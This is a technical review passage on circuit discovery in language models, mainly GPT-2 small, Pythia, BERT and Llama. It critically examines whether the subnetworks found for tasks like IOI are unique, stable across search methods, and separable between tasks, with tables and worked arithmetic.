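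The search may be one reason such edges recur, since including a few edges that many routes need is an easy way to pass the completeness test. The result also means that the two IOI subnetworks are not backups for each other in the usual sense. If the model had two independent finder–copier pairs, it would still give the right answer after losing one.

### Other search methods are unstable too

ACDC has no random step, but it must test the heads in some order, and the order within a layer is arbitrary. Chen and colleagues shuffled that order and changed nothing else. On IOI with values from altered prompts, the circuits averaged 353 edges, of which 174 appeared every time. With zeros instead, the circuits averaged 2,195 edges, of which only 302 appeared every time. The heads' index numbers have no meaning, so the differences among circuits within each setting come entirely from the method.

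Replacing only the names in the IOI prompts, "John" and "Mary" with "Bob" and "Alice", changed which edges EAP ranked highest, although it should not alter how the model does the task. The circuits found with the original and replacement names overlapped less as EAP kept more edges.

The Edge Pruning results are more informative because they show what makes the choice of subnetwork less arbitrary. Chen and colleagues ran Edge Pruning from different random starts with two losses. One rewards only the right answer, as DiscoGP's does. The other is Edge Pruning's original loss, the KL divergence from the full model over the whole vocabulary.

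| Task and loss | Lowest overlap between runs | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| IOI, right answer only | 6.4% | 98.7% |
| IOI, KL divergence | 34.0% | 97.0% |
| Docstring, right answer only | 10.9% | 99.8% |
| Docstring, KL divergence | 34.4% | 88.3% |

With KL divergence as the metric on IOI, 226 edges, nearly half of an average circuit, appeared in every run. A circuit has fewer ways to reproduce the model's whole output than to rank one name above another. Part of the variety in subnetworks therefore arises because the usual tasks require so little, and a stricter test of fidelity would probably rule out many of these subnetworks.

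### IOI with three edges

Chen and colleagues next looked at the edges that recur. They took the edges common to several IOI subnetworks and kept only those on a path from input to output. Eleven edges still scored over 90% alone. An exhaustive search through these 11 then found a chain of three that scores 86.7% with everything else set to zero:

1. from the input to the first MLP,
2. from the first MLP to the value input of head 10.7 (the eighth head in the eleventh block, since both counts start at zero),
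3. from head 10.7 to the output.

A circuit with only three edges can still contain many weights, because the edges are whole connections between unpruned components. The first MLP alone has about 4.7 million weights, three times as many as DiscoGP's joint mask keeps for IOI.

The wiring suggests how such a chain could tell which name appeared twice, though this is an inference, not an experimental result. Head 10.7 gets nothing at its query and key inputs, so its queries and keys are constant across positions. All its attention scores are therefore equal, and it spreads its attention evenly over the prompt. Its values come from the first MLP, which processes each position separately, so each value depends only on the token there and its position. The head can therefore only add up one contribution per token.

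In Wang and colleagues' original study of IOI, this head was a negative name mover, which lowers the score of the name it attends to. The repeated name appears twice in the prompt, so the chain should lower its score twice.

The prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" has 14 tokens, counting the comma. If full attention to a name would lower its logit by 14, attention spread evenly over the tokens would lower the logit of "Mary" by 1 and that of "John", which appears twice, by 2. This would leave "Mary" ahead by 1. The chain would solve the task by counting how often each name appears, without comparing one name with another.

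This account fits what we know about the score, since counting works in both name orders that the prompts mix. It also explains why the chain makes mistakes. For example, if full attention to a name lowers "Mary" by 42 and "John" by 14, and each mention gets 1/14 of the attention, then one mention of Mary lowers "Mary" by 3 and two mentions of John lower "John" by 2. The chain then wrongly ranks "John" higher.

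Researchers could test this account. If it is correct, errors should depend on which two names are used, and accuracy should fall to about 50% on prompts that mention each name twice. The chain should also often rank both names below ordinary words, because it lowers both. This can't be seen from a score that compares only the two names.

If the account is right, the chain is a clear case of a subnetwork that works differently from the full model. In the full model, head 10.7 uses its queries and keys to find the correct name, then lowers that name's score. Run alone, the same head produces the correct answer because it can no longer select which tokens to attend to.

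### Are the three edges indispensable?

At first they seem to be, at least as a group. Subnetworks that lose all three drop to about 50%, as described above. When Chen and colleagues excluded all three from the search, it found no IOI subnetwork with more than 80% accuracy.

They then split the task by name order. The right answer is the first name in "ABBA" prompts, such as the one about Mary and John above, and the second in "BABA" prompts, such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". For each order separately, the search found accurate subnetworks that exclude the three edges and use less than 3.5% of the model's edges. Their complements scored 48.0% and 49.2%. Chen and colleagues conclude that the core looks indispensable only when researchers treat IOI as a single task.

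A simpler explanation is that with only one name order, copying by position is again enough for a perfect score. Splitting the task removes the difficulty that the three edges seem to solve. Running the ABBA subnetworks on BABA prompts would show whether this is right, because a subnetwork that copies by position would get nearly all of them wrong.

The full GPT-2 small model seems to treat the ABBA and BABA name orders somewhat differently, which is another reason one search may not find everything. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traces a separate circuit for each IOI prompt and groups the circuits by similarity. In GPT-2 small, they fall cleanly into an ABBA group and a BABA group. They don't group clearly by the wording of the 15 templates, and the two orders share many signals. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* argues that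 no circuit can cover a whole task, because prompts with different templates tend to activate different circuits and people can phrase a task in countless ways.

Chen and colleagues also removed the three edges from the otherwise intact model, one, two or three at a time.

| Core edges removed | Accuracy of the full model |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Any one | 99.8–99.9% |
| Any two | 31.3–31.6% |
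| All three | 31.2% |

They take this as evidence that no single edge is essential. That may be true in the full model, but it cannot be true of the chain alone, because cutting any of its edges disconnects the input from the output.

The middle of the table is hard to explain. The edges form a single chain, so cutting one should do as much damage as cutting all three if the model needs the chain, and cutting two should be harmless if it doesn't. The pattern would make sense if the edges were three parallel routes and the model needed two of them. After head 10.7's edge to the output is cut, its value input can affect the output only through a few components in the last two blocks, yet cutting that input as well lowers accuracy from 99.8% to 31.6%. It is also strange that removing a head that suppresses the right name lowers accuracy at all. Until someone repeats the experiment, the table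 is weak support for any claim about which edges the model needs.

### A theorem about duplicate subnetworks

Chen and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect several subnetworks with little overlap. A model has so many possible subnetworks that some are bound to have nearly the same effect on the output.

For example, suppose four edges raise the right name's lead over the wrong one by 3, 1, 2 and 2. The first two edges together add 4, and so do the last two, so two pairs with no edge in common give the same lead. With a second prompt, the totals have to match there too, so such coincidences become rarer as the number of prompts grows.

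In general, let s_e be a list of numbers giving the effect of edge e on each logit for each prompt. With N prompts and m logits, the list has D = N × m entries. The theorem concerns two sets of edges, A and B, with an overlap of at most τ and nearly equal total effects:

|Σ s_e over A − Σ s_e over B| ≤ δ in every entry.

Under three assumptions, both subnetworks then give the full model's answer on every prompt. First, edges must add their contributions to the residual stream, with no layer normalisation. Second, their effects on the logits must be approximately linear, so that the effect of a set of edges is roughly the sum of its members' effects. Third, on every prompt, the full model's top answer must lead the next by at least γ, and no subnetwork may move any logit by as much as γ/2. For example, if the lead is 3 and each logit moves by less than 1.5, the top answer can't change.

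The theorem assumes that a suitable pair exists. To show that one does, the proof uses the pigeonhole principle. Consider all subnetworks with exactly s of the model's E edges, and suppose that no edge changes any entry by more than B. Each entry of a total effect then lies between −sB and sB. Dividing that range into steps of width δ gives at most about

K = (2sB/δ + 1)^D

cells. If there are more subnetworks than cells, at least two must share a cell, and their effects differ by at most δ. To get a pair with low overlap, the average cell has to hold more subnetworks than could overlap heavily with any one of them. If V is the number that could, the condition is

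C(E, s) / K > 1 + V,

where C(E, s) is the number of ways to choose s edges out of E.

The theorem gives less support to the experiments than it seems. Two subnetworks in the same cell agree with each other, but they might both be wrong. In the proof, their agreement with the full model comes from the margin assumption, which already requires pruned logits to stay close to the original ones. The linear approximation is also doubtful for subnetworks that lose 97% of the edges, and layer normalisation can greatly magnify what is left.

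The counting condition is also demanding. With s = 1,000 of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges, an overlap of at most 5%, and edges that each move a logit by at most δ, it holds only up to D = 6, or three prompts with two names each. This is a worst-case bound, and real duplicates may be far more common because an edge's effects on similar prompts are related. The argument makes duplicate subnetworks unsurprising, but the evidence that IOI has them comes from the searches.

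### Checking every possibility in small networks

If a search returns different subnetworks for the same task, the search method may be at fault. Researchers can rule this out in networks small enough to test every candidate. According to Makou and colleagues, Méloux and colleagues did so in 2025 with small multilayer perceptrons that had learned Boolean functions, which turn true-or-false inputs into a true-or-false output. Many different circuits reproduced the network's output without error. A single circuit could also be interpreted in several ways, and several algorithms matched the same network's internal states. The number of valid explanations grew quickly with the size of the network.

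These are toy networks, and it isn't known how much the result depends on how they were built or trained. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* describes the conditions that produce equivalent circuits as poorly understood, and varies the architecture and training of similar networks to look for those conditions.

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) studies pretrained language models from three families, testing every subset of a small group of neurons that seems responsible for a model's answer to a question. Alternative working subsets were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. The number of working subnetworks may therefore vary between prompts for the same task, which an average over the task would not show.

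### Alternatives and backups

A model can also have a second way to do a task that it hardly uses until the main one is damaged. Wang and colleagues found backup name mover heads in GPT-2 small, which take over when researchers remove the main ones. McGrath and colleagues described the same behaviour more generally in 2023 and called it the hydra effect, though other researchers call it self-repair.

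Backups make removal tests understate a head's importance. Suppose a head adds 3 to the right name's lead, and a backup that normally adds nothing adds 2 once the head is gone. Removing the head then lowers the lead by only 1, a third of what the head contributes.

Chen and colleagues say their subnetworks are not backups of this kind, because the alternatives are already active while the intact model runs. Their accuracy tests can't establish that. A subnetwork run alone may lack the main heads, and backups become active when those heads are missing. A subnetwork built from backup heads could therefore score 100% even if they did little in the intact model. To tell the two cases apart, researchers would have to check what the subnetwork's components contribute in the intact model.

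According to Makou and colleagues, Dutta and colleagues (2024) found several parallel routes active at the same time in Llama-2 7B while it was reasoning step by step. Each route wrote the answer to the residual stream using a different part of the text, such as the question or the model's own earlier reasoning.

### One mechanism behind many circuits?

Makou and colleagues reach a different conclusion after testing whether circuits that look different do different things. In their copying task, the model is given five random words, a target word, ten more random words, and then the first five again. It has to predict the target next, and this rule is the same whatever the words are. The researchers drew the words from four frequency bands, ranging from rare to very common in the training data, plus a mixed control. They ran ACDC on three fresh datasets for each of these five conditions in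 each of five Pythia models, which produced 75 circuits.

| Model | Edges kept | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 30.9% | 79.5% | 76.3% |
| Pythia-160M | 12.3% | 58.9% | 55.7% |
| Pythia-410M | 4.4% | 44.6% | 43.0% |
| Pythia-1B | 9.1% | 47.8% | 46.5% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2.8% | 38.5% | 36.6% |

Circuits from different bands overlap a little less than circuits from the same band, and the difference is statistically reliable in every model. But two circuits from the same band differ almost as much as two from different bands, so a difference in edges alone does not show that the models handle rare and common words with different circuits.

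Most of the circuits also worked on bands other than their own. The main exception was in the largest model, where circuits found with common words scored 71.7% on rare words, while circuits found with rare words scored 92.1% on common ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this gap to size, because the circuits found with rare words were larger and contained most of the edges in the circuits found with common words. The gap did not appear when they repeated the main tests on subject-verb agreement.

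The researchers then sorted the edges by how many of the five conditions had selected them. Edges that belonged to only one band scored 0% when run alone. Adding them to the edges shared by all five conditions raised accuracy, but it helped the other bands 81–97% as much as their own. Only 1–2% of these single-band edges were selected for the same band in all three datasets. They seem to be useful but interchangeable, and the search seems to pick them more or less at random.

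Whether the shared core is sufficient depends heavily on how it is defined. The edges found in all five conditions recovered between 13.7% and 71.4% of the circuits' accuracy, with the lowest figure in the largest model. The edges found in most conditions recovered at least 99% in every model above 70 million weights. If Makou and colleagues had looked only at the edges found in all five conditions, they might have concluded that the larger models have no sufficient core.

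Two further experiments support their reading. Swapping internal values between prompts from different bands showed that the models represent the bands in interchangeable ways. In the second experiment, they trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, either copying from the prompt or recalling a memorised pair. Removing components directly had shown that the two rules relied on different components in six of these models, and the same circuit tests detected the difference. The tests can therefore find separate mechanisms, though they could miss very small differences.

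### Counting only the edges that were chosen

The way researchers run a circuit can hide these differences between edges. Many studies keep every outgoing edge of any component that has at least one edge in the circuit, which Makou and colleagues call source-level evaluation. If a head has 100 outgoing edges and the circuit contains one of them, the test also keeps the other 99. Two circuits with no edges in common can then become the same circuit if their edges start from the same components.

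Edge-level evaluation keeps only the chosen edges. In the most extreme case, accuracy was 85 percentage points higher at source level than at edge level. So a circuit can appear to work at source level when most of its performance comes from connections that the search discarded.

Even at edge level, these circuits are not self-contained. The search replaced removed values with values from altered prompts. When Makou and colleagues used averages instead, accuracy on the circuits' own bands ranged from 14% to 68%. When they used zeros, the larger models' accuracy fell to near chance. The circuits' shared core may therefore lack connections that a subnetwork would need to run alone.

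### Where the two accounts part

Both studies show that one run of a search cannot identify "the" circuit for a task, and that a different set of edges is poor evidence of a different mechanism. But they measure different things. Chen and colleagues deliberately make their subnetworks differ, replace the values of removed edges with zeros, and count the edges found in every search. Makou and colleagues let ACDC select edges without requiring the circuits to differ, replace the missing values with ones from altered prompts, and also count edges found in most conditions. The circuits Makou and colleagues found overlap by at least 37% on average, so the claim that they all share a mechanism may not extend to a pair that overlaps by 4%.

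Makou and colleagues have the better evidence on whether the computation is the same, because they exchanged internal values as well as comparing scores. Accuracy alone can't show whether two IOI subnetworks compute the answer in the same way. Exchanging internal values between the two low-overlap IOI subnetworks would be a fairer test. If the second still predicted the right name after receiving the first one's values for a head that both contain, their different wiring would probably be carrying the same information.

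The three-edge chain is the most likely exception. If it works by counting names, it differs from the mechanism Wang and colleagues described, in which some heads detect the repeated name and stop others from copying it. GPT-2 small would then contain at least two ways to do IOI, though the intact model may never use the chain to answer correctly.

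## Are the subnetworks for different tasks separate?

The subnetworks for different tasks are only partly separate. Circuits made of whole attention heads and MLPs are largely the same even for unrelated tasks. Sets of single neurons are more specific to a task, but they vary from prompt to prompt. In GPT-2 small, subnetworks for similar grammar tasks mostly still worked when merged, but merging did much more harm in a model trained to edit strings.

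The subnetworks for two tasks can be called separate if they share few elements, if removing one leaves the other task unharmed, or if both still work when merged. None of these properties guarantees the others. For example, two subnetworks with 1,000 edges each might share only ten, or 0.5% of their combined edges, but if both tasks need those ten, removing either subnetwork breaks both tasks.

Two subnetworks that share no weights can also interfere when merged. Suppose a neuron outputs its input if that input is positive and zero otherwise. The first subnetwork keeps one of the neuron's weights, which contributes 3 to its input, and the second keeps another, which contributes −4 on the same prompt. In the merged subnetwork the neuron's input is −1, so it outputs 0 instead of the 3 it outputs in the first subnetwork alone.

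### Merging the grammar subnetworks

Yu and colleagues merged DiscoGP's subnetworks for the six agreement tasks in pairs, keeping every weight and edge that either contained. The table gives each subnetwork's accuracy on its own task, alone and after merging with each of the other five.

| Task | Alone | Merged, average | Merged, range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pronoun gender | 99.0% | 92.5% | 91.3–94.0% |
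| Pronoun number | 100% | 89.9% | 80.3–98.0% |
| Determiner–noun | 94.7% | 95.9% | 92.3–99.7% |
| Same, irregular noun | 95.3% | 95.5% | 90.5–100% |
| Same, with adjective | 96.0% | 92.5% | 90.3–94.4% |
| Same, with both | 95.7% | 93.2% | 91.2–94.9% |

Merging subnetworks lowered accuracy in 26 of the 30 cases, usually by a few points. In the worst case, adding the subnetwork for irregular nouns cut accuracy on pronoun number from 100% to 80.3%, a loss of about two fifths of the lead over guessing.

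The result could have been worse, because a part that works alone can fail when some of the rest of the model is restored, as the six pieces for "The princess lost" did. But the experiment needs a control in which each subnetwork gains a random set of weights and edges of the same size. If that did equally little harm, the subnetworks would be tolerant of additions in general, whatever task they came from.

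The tasks are also very alike. The four determiner–noun tasks differ only in whether the noun is irregular and whether an adjective comes before it, so merging two of their subnetworks is close to merging two subnetworks for the same task. The two pronoun tasks also use similar sentence templates. Merging the subnetworks for IOI and factual recall would be a harder test.

Yu and colleagues hope merged subnetworks could eventually perform more complex tasks without a new search. Each prompt in this experiment required only one of the two abilities, so the results don't show whether the abilities can be used together.

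### How much overlap is a lot?

Yu and colleagues also measured the overlap of six of the 15 possible pairs.

| Pair | Edge overlap | Weight overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Pronoun gender, determiner–noun | 14.9% | 2.7% |
| Pronoun number, determiner–noun | 16.2% | 1.1% |
| Pronoun number, pronoun gender | 18.3% | 0.9% |
| Determiner–noun, irregular noun | 21.1% | 4.7% |
| Determiner–noun, with adjective | 18.5% | 5.0% |
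| Determiner–noun, with both | 18.2% | 6.1% |

They conclude that similar tasks have similar subnetworks. The edge overlaps do point that way, but the differences are only a few percentage points.

An overlap of 15% may sound low, but chance would produce far less. The first pair shares 251 edges, which make up 14.86% of the edges in either subnetwork. Together the two subnetworks therefore contain about 1,690 different edges, and their sizes add up to about 1,940. Two random sets with that total size would share the most edges if they were equally large, and even then they would share only

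970 × 970 / 32,491 ≈ 29 edges.

The real pair shares almost nine times as many edges as expected by chance, and the other pairs share between nine and twelve times as many.

A more useful comparison is with the overlap between two searches for the same task. When Chen and colleagues ran unpenalised searches for these agreement tasks from different starting points, the pairs of subnetworks they listed overlapped by 20–26%. The comparison is rough because their masks covered only edges, but subnetworks for two different agreement tasks seem to overlap nearly as much as two subnetworks for the same one. The overlap figures are therefore poor evidence that GPT-2 small uses different parts for these tasks.

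The weight overlaps are lower, and Yu and colleagues conjecture that weights store information while edges direct its use. However, their numbers are inconsistent. Their main results give about 159,000 weights for the determiner–noun agreement subnetwork and 207,000 for its irregular version. They report that the two share 69,364 weights, which would be an overlap of 23%, not the 4.7% they give. The overlaps may come from different masks than the main results, but until that is clear, they are weak evidence.

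### Merging circuits that edit strings

Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025), in *Circuit Compositions*, had already merged circuits for different tasks. Their main experiments used a transformer with about 58 million weights that learned its task from data. It has an encoder that processes the input and a decoder that generates the output. The model is small and is not a model of ordinary language. They used toy models built with the compiler Tracr only to check their search method, which recovered the known circuits exactly. Yu and colleagues mistakenly describe the work as limited to these toy models.

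It learned ten ways of editing strings. Four of them take two strings and either join them or delete one. The other six take one string:

| Operation | Result for A B C D |
|---|---|
| Copy | A B C D |
| Echo | A B C D D |
| Repeat | A B C D A B C D |
| Reverse | D C B A |
| Swap | D B C A |
| Shift | B C D A |

For each operation, Mondorf and colleagues trained a mask over the individual numbers that the attention layers and MLPs output. They used continuous sparsification, as Chang and Bergen did for bigrams, and replaced the removed numbers with averages over that operation's prompts. The circuits kept between 13% of the numbers (for copying) and 39% (for one of the joining operations). An answer counted as correct only if the whole output string was right, which is a harder test than choosing between two words.

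By this measure the six single-string circuits were fairly separate. They scored 86–99% on their own operations and usually close to zero on the others. The main exception was copying, which the repeat circuit did correctly 90% of the time, the echo circuit 83% and the swap circuit 65%. The copy circuit, however, never scored above 16% on the other five operations. This makes sense if copying is one step of the other operations.

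Two circuits can share many elements even when one fails at the other's task. The circuits for reverse, swap and shift overlap by 36–42%, while random sets of the same size would overlap by about 9%. Yet the reverse circuit gets only 1% of swaps right and no shifts.

The averages may account for some of the separation between the circuits. Every prompt names an operation, and the averages for the copy circuit come only from copy prompts, so they could supply the instruction to copy. That would explain why the circuit kept copying when given a swap prompt. Rerunning it with averages over all ten operations would show how much of the separation comes from the circuit itself.

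Merging the repeat and reverse circuits gave these accuracies:

| Task | Repeat circuit | Reverse circuit | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat | 86% | 0% | 69% |
| Reverse | 12% | 96% | 10% |
| Copy | 90% | 0% | 80% |
| Echo | 6% | 0% | 78% |

The merged circuit lost almost all of its ability to reverse a string but gained the ability to echo one. Mondorf and colleagues take the gain as a sign of some modularity. Composition in the usual sense would instead reverse A B C D and then repeat it, giving D C B A D C B A. The full model can echo strings perfectly, and the researchers suggest that merging moved the activations towards another task the model had learned.

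A merger of the swap and reverse circuits also did worse than each circuit did alone on its own task, scoring 60% instead of 94% on swaps and 45% instead of 96% on reversals. In both mergers, performance fell more on the second circuit's task, possibly because the averages came from the first circuit's task.

These losses are much larger than those in GPT-2 small, possibly because the string circuits need different outputs for the same input. Given A B C D, the repeat circuit has to output A first, while the reverse circuit has to output D first. A subnetwork that matches "this" with "sketch" is less likely to interfere with the choice between "himself" and "herself". The good results for grammar may therefore depend on choosing tasks that rarely conflict.

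### Does removing one part spare the other tasks?

Early studies that removed subnetworks found some evidence that they are separate. In *Break It Down* (2023), Lepori, Serre and Pavlick asked whether networks solve a complex task by dividing it into simpler ones. They used pruning to find subnetworks for the simpler tasks in vision and language models, and could often remove one while the others kept working.

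According to *The Heuristic Core* (Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen, 2024), Bayazit and colleagues (2023) found a subnetwork in GPT-2 that was responsible for most of its factual knowledge, and removing it did not harm tasks that need little knowledge. The same paper mentions a contrasting result by Zhang and colleagues, who found that less than 1% of a language model's parameters were vital for its competence in 30 languages. Those parameters would look important for any task in those languages, so to show that a subnetwork is specific to one task, researchers also need to measure how much removing it harms other tasks.

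Li and Subramani did this for six tasks: two-digit addition, Boolean expressions, IOI, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects in the prompt, and an easy and a hard set of science exam questions. They tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, along with Qwen3-4B.

For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they scored the nodes and kept the top 10% as that prompt's circuit. The task's circuit consists of the nodes that appear in at least half of the prompt circuits. They did this separately with each of two scoring methods, EAP-IG and RelP. EAP-IG is the version of edge attribution patching that averages the gradient between two inputs. RelP (relevance patching) uses a gradient calculated as if attention patterns and normalisation scales were fixed.

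Reuse is the average share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. If a prompt's circuit has 20 nodes and 17 of them are in the task's circuit, reuse for that prompt is 85%. The second measure, the specificity gap, is

accuracy lost without the task's own circuit − average accuracy lost without another task's circuit.

If removing the addition circuit lowers the addition score by 60 points, and removing any one of the other five circuits lowers it by 58 points on average, the difference is 2 points.

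| Nodes and method | Median reuse | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLPs, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLPs, RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| MLP neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| MLP neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Circuits of attention heads and MLPs are consistent across a task's prompts but hardly specific to the task, since removing another task's circuit hurts performance about as much as removing the task's own. Circuits of neurons are much more specific, but only a small part of each prompt's circuit recurs across the task's prompts.

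### Why whole heads and MLPs look shared

The circuits of attention heads and MLPs that EAP-IG finds for two different tasks overlap by 56% on average. The circuits that EAP-IG and RelP find for the same task overlap by only 23%. The choice of search method therefore affects the circuit more than the choice of task does.

Circuits for different tasks overlap partly because the model has few MLPs. Gemma 2 2B has 234 nodes, of which 26 are MLPs, and MLPs make up more than 90% of the nodes in its EAP-IG circuits. A circuit with a tenth of the model's nodes would have about 23, including at least 21 MLPs. Any two such circuits must share at least 16 MLPs, whatever the tasks.

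The small specificity gap may have a similar cause. If two circuits each contain most of a model's MLPs, and removing either one leaves the model unable to answer anything, the gap is zero whatever else the circuits contain. The RelP circuits, by contrast, had an average necessity of only 0.11, compared with 0.56 for EAP-IG, so removing them did little more harm than removing random components. These results are good evidence that such circuits don't isolate a task, but weaker evidence that the model has no task-specific heads.

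Li and Subramani looked for task-specific components more directly. Using only nodes that appeared in every prompt's circuit, they divided each pair of circuits into a shared part and two exclusive parts. Removing the shared part did the most damage on every task except addition. Removing a task's exclusive part usually hurt other tasks at least as much as that task. But when they removed addition's exclusive part, addition lost 95% of its accuracy while the other tasks lost 25%, so these models seem to have some components that matter mainly for addition.

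In Llama-3.2-3B, 14 MLPs and 3 attention heads appeared in the circuits for all six tasks. One of the heads attends nearly eight times as much to the start-of-text marker as to the body of the prompt. The other two attend to whichever tokens matter for the task.

These findings complicate earlier work on shared circuits. As Li and Subramani recount, Merullo and colleagues (2024) found that the IOI circuit in GPT-2 Medium shares 78% of its attention heads with the circuit for a task about coloured objects. Lan and colleagues (2024) found a shared circuit for related tasks that continue a sequence. Both groups took the shared components as evidence of a shared algorithm. But addition and science questions also share most of their circuits, and they presumably use different algorithms, so shared components are better evidence of a shared algorithm when unrelated tasks don't share them too.

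### What smaller units gain and lose

Neuron circuits are also far smaller, which could explain part of their specificity. With a median reuse of 3.9%, the neurons that an average prompt's circuit shares with the task's circuit make up about 0.4% of the model's neurons. Each neuron in the task's circuit appears in at least half of the prompt circuits, so the task's circuit can be at most twice that size, or 0.8% of the model's neurons. Removing so few neurons should harm other tasks less than removing a tenth of the heads and MLPs.

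Size can't be the whole explanation, though, because removing the neuron circuits lowered accuracy on their own tasks by about 51 points more than removing random neurons did. A small set of neurons therefore matters a great deal for a typical task, but removing the IOI neuron circuit had no effect on accuracy. These circuits could not include attention heads, and in GPT-2 small, at least, heads are mainly responsible for moving the name.

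The low reuse is harder to interpret because a tenth of the neurons, between 23,000 and 35,000, is selected for every prompt, and many of them probably have small, nearly equal scores. A slight change in a prompt could then replace thousands of the selected neurons without changing the computation much. Weighting neurons by importance would show whether the most important ones are more stable across prompts.

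Some variation within a task may be real, because two addition problems or two science questions can depend on different stored information. Recalling two different capital cities seemed to do so in DiscoGP's factual-recall subnetworks. A single mask for a whole task hides this variation until someone tests the mask on new prompts.

Li and Subramani also tried a third kind of unit on Gemma 2 2B, the directions found by a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network trained to express a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large collection, in the hope that each direction has one meaning. Circuits made of these directions were about as specific as neuron circuits, with a gap of 28.3% of the original accuracy compared with 29.7% for neurons, and only slightly more consistent.

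The experiments cover only tasks with short answers and test only removal, so the 29-point gap does not mean researchers have found separate self-contained subnetworks.

### A core that two tasks share

Bhaskar and colleagues studied what subnetworks have in common in a smaller model, BERT. They trained it on MNLI, where the model has to decide whether one sentence follows from another. They then pruned it 12 times from different random starting points, each time replacing the outputs of half its heads and MLPs with averages.

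All 12 subnetworks scored within about 3 percentage points of the full model on ordinary test questions. But their scores ranged from 4.1% to 50.2%, compared with 33.0% for the full model, on questions designed to detect the shortcut of answering that one sentence follows from another if it repeats the same words. For example, "The actor ran" does not follow from "If the artist slept, the actor ran". Subnetworks for one task can thus look equivalent until a test distinguishes between the rules they might follow, as happened with the weight-sparse circuits for IOI.

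Different behaviour did not mean separate parts. Nine attention heads appeared in all 12 subnetworks and also in 12 smaller ones that had lost 70% of their components. Random subnetworks of the smaller size would almost never agree like this, since 144 heads with a 30% chance of surviving each time give

144 × 0.3¹² ≈ 0.00008

heads common to all 12. Four of the nine heads attend between repeated words, which suggests that they detect the overlap that the shortcut relies on. Bhaskar and colleagues call the nine heads the heuristic core.

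The model relies on the heuristic heads to answer difficult questions. Removing three of them lowered accuracy from 86.7% to 3.6% on pairs such as "The doctor advised the president" and "The president advised the doctor", but only from 83.3% to 80.4% on ordinary questions. The model apparently needs to know which words recur before other heads can check whether their order has changed. The heuristic heads also appeared first during training, and the model later got better at the difficult questions by using more heads.

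Five of the nine heads from MNLI also mattered for another task. In a second copy of BERT, trained to decide whether two questions mean the same thing, eight heads appeared in every subnetwork, including these five. Random choices of eight and nine heads would have 0.5 heads in common on average. One of the five was especially important for the difficult questions in both tasks. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that these heads already compared words before BERT was trained on either task.

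Both tasks compare two sentences, so it is unsurprising that they share a word-matching step. This sharing is more informative than the overlap in Llama because the shared heads have a recognisable function that both tasks need. It also means that a self-contained subnetwork for one task will contain part of the other's. The search could have removed MLPs but never did in these experiments, which is further evidence that MLPs are too large a unit for separating tasks.

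### Directions instead of neurons

Removing a direction can separate functions that share neurons, as it did for the three features stored in two neurons. With only two functions, the separation can be complete. Suppose task A depends on a number a, task B depends on a number b, and two neurons hold a + b and a − b. Setting either neuron to zero damages both tasks. But half the neurons' sum is a and half their difference is b, so we can remove either number along its own direction and keep the other.

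Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, turned this idea into a series of tests. They multiply a layer's activations by a matrix Q and divide the result into three blocks, one for each function and one for everything else. They try three kinds of matrix, each less restricted than the one before:

- A permutation only reorders the neurons, so it works if each function has its own.
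- An orthogonal matrix rotates the activations, so it works if the functions use directions at right angles, as in the example above.
- An invertible matrix also allows directions at other angles. It would be needed if the neurons held a + b and b, for instance. The researchers limit how far it can stretch some directions relative to others.

Convincing evidence that two subnetworks are separate would show that removing each one harms only its own task. Neuroscientists call this a double dissociation. It is a stricter test than measuring which neurons are active during each task, because an active neuron may not be needed.

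Saha and colleagues ran this test on small recurrent networks, which process an input step by step, after training them on 11 tasks from cognitive science. One task required responding in the opposite direction to a signal, and another required choosing the stronger of two signals. The researchers scored the double dissociation with an index that also accounts for damage to the wrong task.

| Matrix | Networks with softplus neurons | Networks with tanh neurons |
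|---|---|---|
| None (neurons assigned by activity) | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Orthogonal | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Invertible | 0.70 | 0.47 |

When the neurons applied the nonlinear function tanh to their inputs instead of softplus, assigning neurons to tasks found no separation, and a search for a better assignment reached a separation of only 0.08. Learned directions did separate the two tasks in the same networks, so failing to find separate neurons is not evidence that the computations for the two tasks are inseparable.

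The evidence from language models is less direct. Saha and colleagues trained one block to represent a sentence's grammar and the other its meaning, then checked which sentences each block placed close together. In one test, a sentence with the same grammatical pattern was mixed in with 70 paraphrases. The score would be 1 if only the grammar block ever ranked that sentence first, and 0 if both blocks did so equally often. It was 0.33 with a permutation, 0.85 with a rotation and 0.94 with an invertible matrix.

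This shows that the two kinds of information lie along different directions, but not that the model uses them separately. The researchers did not test how removing a block changes a language model's predictions, and they suggest behavioural tests as a next step. Paraphrases also tend to share words, which makes matching by meaning easier.

A flexible matrix could in principle create a separation that the model doesn't use, just as a mask can create a subnetwork from random weights. Saha and colleagues report control experiments that count against this explanation. But the directions are in the model's activations, so finding them does not identify weights that could run alone. Methods that rewrite the weights, such as parameter decomposition, try to identify such weights.

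Li and Subramani tested directions learned by sparse autoencoders and found them no more specific to individual tasks than neurons. One likely reason is that the autoencoders were trained to describe activations in general, whereas Saha and colleagues trained their directions to separate two functions chosen in advance. Applying the same removal test to both kinds of direction, on the same language model and tasks, would show whether that difference in training matters.
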